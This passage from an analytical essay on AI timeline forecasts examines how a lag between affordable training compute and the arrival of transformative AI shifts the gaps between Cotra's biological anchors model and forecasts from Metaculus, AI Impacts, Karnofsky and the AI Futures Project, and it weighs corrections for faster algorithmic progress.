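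| Lag | TAI by 2036 | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 46% | 78% | 2052 |
| 1 year | 16% | 44% | 77% | 2053 |
| 5 years | 10% | 36.5% | 75% | 2057 |
| 15 years | About 0% | 16% | 69% | 2067 |

For the 15-year lag, a straight line from 2030 to 2050 would give 17.5% by 2050, but Cotra's curve is slightly below that line in the 2030s. The figures for 2100 assume a steady rise after 2052. The real curve probably flattens towards the end of the century, so a lag would reduce the 2100 figures even less.

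A five-year lag removes about 40% of the probability that TAI arrives by 2036, 20% of the probability by 2050 and only 4% of the probability by 2100. The lag therefore matters most to people planning for the next decade or so, and very little to someone who only wants to know whether TAI will arrive this century.

Cotra told Filan that TAI might also arrive before training it becomes affordable. If it arrived five years before, the probability of TAI by 2050 would be a little over 50%, and the median arrival date would be 2047.

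These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty about the training requirement. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. For a roughly brain-sized network, her median requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. At the simplified calculation's three to four years per order of magnitude, that range corresponds to 21 to 28 years, which is longer than even a 15-year lag.

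### When a lag makes the disagreement larger

Let A be the median affordability date and E the median date from a forecast of some later event. After allowing for a fixed lag of L years, the gap between them is

E − A − L

A positive lag brings the forecasts closer together if E is later than A, at least until the lag exceeds the original gap. It pushes them further apart if E is earlier than A.

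Cotra's model and Metaculus are an example of the second case. On 11 October 2022, Epoch AI recorded a Metaculus median of 2039 for general AI. That is 13 years before the model's median affordability date of 2052, even though someone must pay to train a system before anyone can announce it. If building and training the system takes two years, training must be affordable by 2037 for an announcement in 2039, which widens the gap to 15 years. A five-year lag widens it to 18.

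The forecasts also disagree at probabilities other than the median. In October 2022 the Metaculus forecast gave a 29% probability of general AI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Cotra's 2020 curve reaches 29% in about 2041 and, if interpolated linearly to 2100, 63% in about 2074. The required lag is therefore about −11 years at 29%, −13 at the median and −24 at 63%. As with Samotsvety's forecast, the likely reasons are that the forecasters expected faster progress or had a less demanding system in mind.

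Some of the 13-year gap may reflect news about AI, because the Metaculus forecast was made more than two years after Cotra's. Cotra dated her draft July 2020, and Metaculus opened its question on 23 August 2020. By 2022 Cotra's median for TAI was 2040, one year later than the Metaculus median.

A lag doesn't explain the remaining one-year gap either. Cotra's 2022 date already allows for development delays, so the only delay left to add is the time between finishing a system and describing it publicly. If that takes six months, her forecast implies an announcement in mid-2040, which widens the gap to a year and a half.

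The forecasts also differ more about the near term than their similar medians suggest. Cotra gave a 15% probability by 2030, about half the Metaculus figure, but their probabilities for 2050 were nearly equal, at 60% and 63%. Any delay before the announcement would lower the probability that her forecast implies for 2030, widening the gap with Metaculus.

Between October 2022 and February 2025, the Metaculus median moved from 2039 to April 2030, a shift larger than most of these lags. An undated copy of the question has a median of November 2031. It is probably slightly older than the February copy, because it has 1,421 forecasters instead of 1,499. Cotra's 2052 is 22 years later than the February median, and nine of those years came from forecasters revising their views after October 2022.

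### Forecasts later than affordability

Two other forecasts in Epoch AI's review are later than Cotra's affordability date, so correcting for a positive lag brings them closer to it. The 2022 AI Impacts survey had a median of 2059 for machines that can do every task, and Karnofsky gave about a 50% chance of TAI by 2060. A five-year lag would reduce the gap from seven years to two for the survey and from eight to three for Karnofsky. The correction to the survey date could be smaller, though, because some respondents may have counted a machine as feasible once somebody could build it, and so allowed no time for building it.

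Karnofsky's forecast is an especially interesting comparison because, as he wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra's method was the biggest input to his thinking about timelines, apart from what he accepted on trust. He put the chance of TAI at more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100. Cotra's curve reaches 10% in 2031 and two-thirds in about 2081, so the required lag is less than five years at 10%, eight years at the median and about 19 years at two-thirds.

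No fixed delay between affordability and arrival fits all three of Karnofsky's probabilities, but a 15% chance that Cotra's estimated amount of compute will never be enough fits them fairly well without any delay. If TAI otherwise arrives as soon as training is affordable, its probability is about 15% by 2036, 46% by 2060 and 66% by 2100. Karnofsky also drew on other models and expert surveys, so his later dates don't show how long he expected the steps after affordability to take.

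### The smaller gaps of 2026

The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts are much closer to the Metaculus median, so even a short lag can explain a noticeable part of the gap. In August, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was the end of 2028 and Lifland's was about 2030. On 26 October the Metaculus median for general AI was November 2030, just under two years after Kokotajlo's date and less than a year after Lifland's.

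Both forecasters gave dates for when a system would exist inside a company, so there is no construction or training time to add. A one-year wait before the company described the system publicly would account for more than half of Kokotajlo's gap and all of Lifland's. The same year would be about 4% of the 28-year lag to AGI that the tournament answers require, and less than 3% of the 39-year lag to TAI. The internal periods known so far have been shorter than a year, from about four weeks to seven months.

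But part of the gap exists because the two groups were forecasting different systems. The automated coder in the group's April forecasts is an earlier milestone than general AI, and it does not have to pass a Turing test or assemble a model car. Kokotajlo's April median for it was mid-2028, more than two years before the October Metaculus median. Attributing all of that time to secrecy assumes that a company could meet the Metaculus conditions as soon as it had automated its coding.

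The superhuman AI researcher is a more advanced milestone, but it is still mainly about AI research. In November the group moved its median for this system to 2027. If that means mid-2027, the gap to the Metaculus date is about 40 months. The group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028. The midpoint of that range is 50%, which puts the median for this broader milestone around the start of 2028 and accounts for six months of the gap. A wait before the announcement as long as GPT-4's accounts for another seven months, leaving 27 months unexplained.

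Some of the remainder probably comes from METR's November report, which only the AI Futures update could take into account, and some from AI Futures' assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown. The Metaculus date could also be later because its question requires the AI to assemble a model car, and even an AI with expert knowledge of every field might lack a robot that can do it. The rest is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

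### Alexander's figures for algorithmic progress

The longer gaps probably come mostly from errors in the affordability date itself. The largest is Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. Her model had algorithms improving by about 30% a year, but Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives the observed rate as 200%, which means the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year.

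The rate Alexander reports corresponds to a halving time of less than eight months, which is faster than any of Cotra's evidence suggested. The image-classifier study gave a halving time of 16 months. For programs that solve a standard set of optimisation problems, the time to a solution halved about every 13 months. A colleague's summary of six other fields gave halving times of 13 to 36 months. Alexander explains that algorithms improve more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simplest gains, than at the frontier of AI.

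He also writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while it actually grew 10.7-fold. The 3.6 figure appears to be a mistake, because he also gives it as the observed growth in physical compute alone. Cotra's rates for spending, hardware prices and algorithms multiply to only about 2.4. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025), the recalculation of Davidson's model that Alexander relies on, gives about 2.5 for the original version. Both forecasts were therefore further from the observed growth than Alexander's comparison suggests.

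He is right that Cotra's compute forecast held up well until 2025. In the simplified calculation, a project buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP that year, and the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26. But at her rates, affordable compute grows only 1.9-fold a year from 2025 onwards. If physical compute continues to grow 3.6-fold a year, the slow spending growth in her model will become a second large error.

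### How far the correction moves the date

According to Alexander, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. Faster growth in compute and algorithms explains only part of the change in date, because Crox also lowered the training requirement.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
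| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The 2030 date is the average of a central, an aggressive and a conservative scenario. Crox assumed that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used the effective compute behind that AI to infer that full automation needs about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, far below Davidson's 10^36. He calls his growth figures uncontroversial but accepts that this lower requirement is more debatable. If the AI of 2024 could do less than he assumed, the requirement would be higher and the date later.

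Changing the growth figures alone moves the date by five or six years, about as much as a five-year lag would, but in the opposite direction. Making both changes moves it by 11 or 12 years, which is more than any ordinary construction or release delay could offset.

Cotra's model responds differently because it limits how much algorithms can ever improve. Alexander says using only her medium-horizon anchor barely changes the result, so the simplified calculation for that anchor is a reasonable test. In the next table, only the rate and limit of algorithmic progress change, starting in 2020.

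| How the training requirement falls | Largest total reduction | Training affordable |
|---|---|---|
| By half every 3 years, as Cotra assumed | Limit not reached | 2046 |
| By half every 16 months, as for image classifiers | 100,000-fold | 2039 |
| To a third every year | 1,000-fold | 2044 |
| To a third every year | 100,000-fold | 2036 |
| To a third every year | No limit | 2032 |

Without a limit on algorithmic progress, the observed rate makes training affordable 14 years earlier, nearly enough to cancel a 15-year lag. With a limit of three orders of magnitude, it makes training affordable only two years earlier, because algorithms would reach the limit in 2026 and a project would then have to wait for cheaper hardware and larger budgets. Alexander thinks correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. In this calculation, that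 is true only if the limit is also raised or removed.

The observed rate of algorithmic progress may not apply to a transformative system. Cotra used a slower rate partly for that reason, and Crox adds that better algorithms may not act as a simple multiplier on compute. Algorithms have clearly improved faster than Cotra assumed, but the compute required for transformative AI may not have fallen by the same factor.

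Faster growth also makes any remaining lag more important. When effective compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, so a five-year lag has the same effect as a hundredfold error in the training requirement. At 10.7-fold growth, a tenfold increase takes less than a year, and the same lag has the effect of a roughly 100,000-fold error. A forecaster who expects AGI around 2030 therefore has more reason to estimate the lag carefully than Cotra had in 2020.

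Crox's own dates omit most of the lag. Davidson's model allows a year for new hardware designs to enter production, but no time for training or deploying an AI system. Crox thinks this makes the final stage of automation too fast, because in the model each improved algorithm immediately speeds up further research.

### Objections to blaming one input

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* faults Cotra's whole method. A rough calculation can work well when each guess is fairly close. With five independent guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. At Cotra's rates, an error of that size would move the affordability date by about two years. But if one guess has no real connection to the quantity it should estimate, the answer could be wrong by any amount. The reply uses the evolution anchor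 as its example because most of the computation in that anchor took place in nematode worms.

If this criticism is right, the 2052 date is unreliable, so adding a lag to it doesn't produce a meaningful arrival date. Alexander argues in defence that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, leaving a plausible one in the middle. According to the reply, this is poor reassurance, because a method that produces absurd extremes may not be trustworthy in the middle either. The medium-horizon anchor has its own justification, but in the calculation with different limits, even a forecast based only on that anchor can move by more than a decade.

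The reply also credits much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute, which lets a model work longer on each problem. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter there agreed that the technique had provided about two years of progress almost free, but doubted this could continue, because running a model for long enough soon costs more than hiring a person. Substituting test-time compute for training compute, as in Davidson's model, could make the lag negative, so that AI would arrive before the affordability date even if the forecast had the right rate of algorithmic progress.

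Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a narrower criticism in 2022, which Alexander quotes. Hobbhahn thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values, rather than ranges, for the rates at which algorithms and hardware prices improve. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. Using ranges would have raised her probability of affordable training by 2030 above 8%. Adding a positive lag can't correct for the missing ranges, because it lowers the early probabilities further.

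The last table applies plausible lags to the main pairs of forecasts. For dates based on affordable compute, the lag before the event is one to five years, or possibly zero for feasibility. For forecasts of a finished system, the lag before the announcement is up to a year.

| Forecasts compared | Gap between medians | Plausible lag | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 2020 model (2052) and Metaculus, October 2022 (2039) | 13 years; Metaculus is earlier | 1 to 5 years | Widens to 14 to 18 years |
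| Cotra's 2020 model (2052) and AI Impacts, 2022 (2059) | 7 years; AI Impacts is later | 0 to 5 years | Narrows to as little as 2 years |
| Cotra's 2020 model (2052) and Karnofsky (2060) | 8 years; Karnofsky is later | 1 to 5 years | Narrows to 3 to 7 years |
| Cotra, 2022 (2040) and Metaculus, October 2022 (2039) | 1 year; Metaculus is earlier | Up to 1 year | Widens to as much as 2 years |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 (end of 2028) and Metaculus, October 2026 (November 2030) | Nearly 2 years; Metaculus is later | Up to 1 year | Narrows to as little as 1 year |
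| Lifland, August 2026 (about 2030) and Metaculus, October 2026 (November 2030) | Less than 1 year; Metaculus is later | Up to 1 year | Narrows and may close |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 (2027) and Metaculus, October 2026 (November 2030) | 3 to 4 years; Metaculus is later | Up to 1 year | Narrows to as little as 2 to 3 years |
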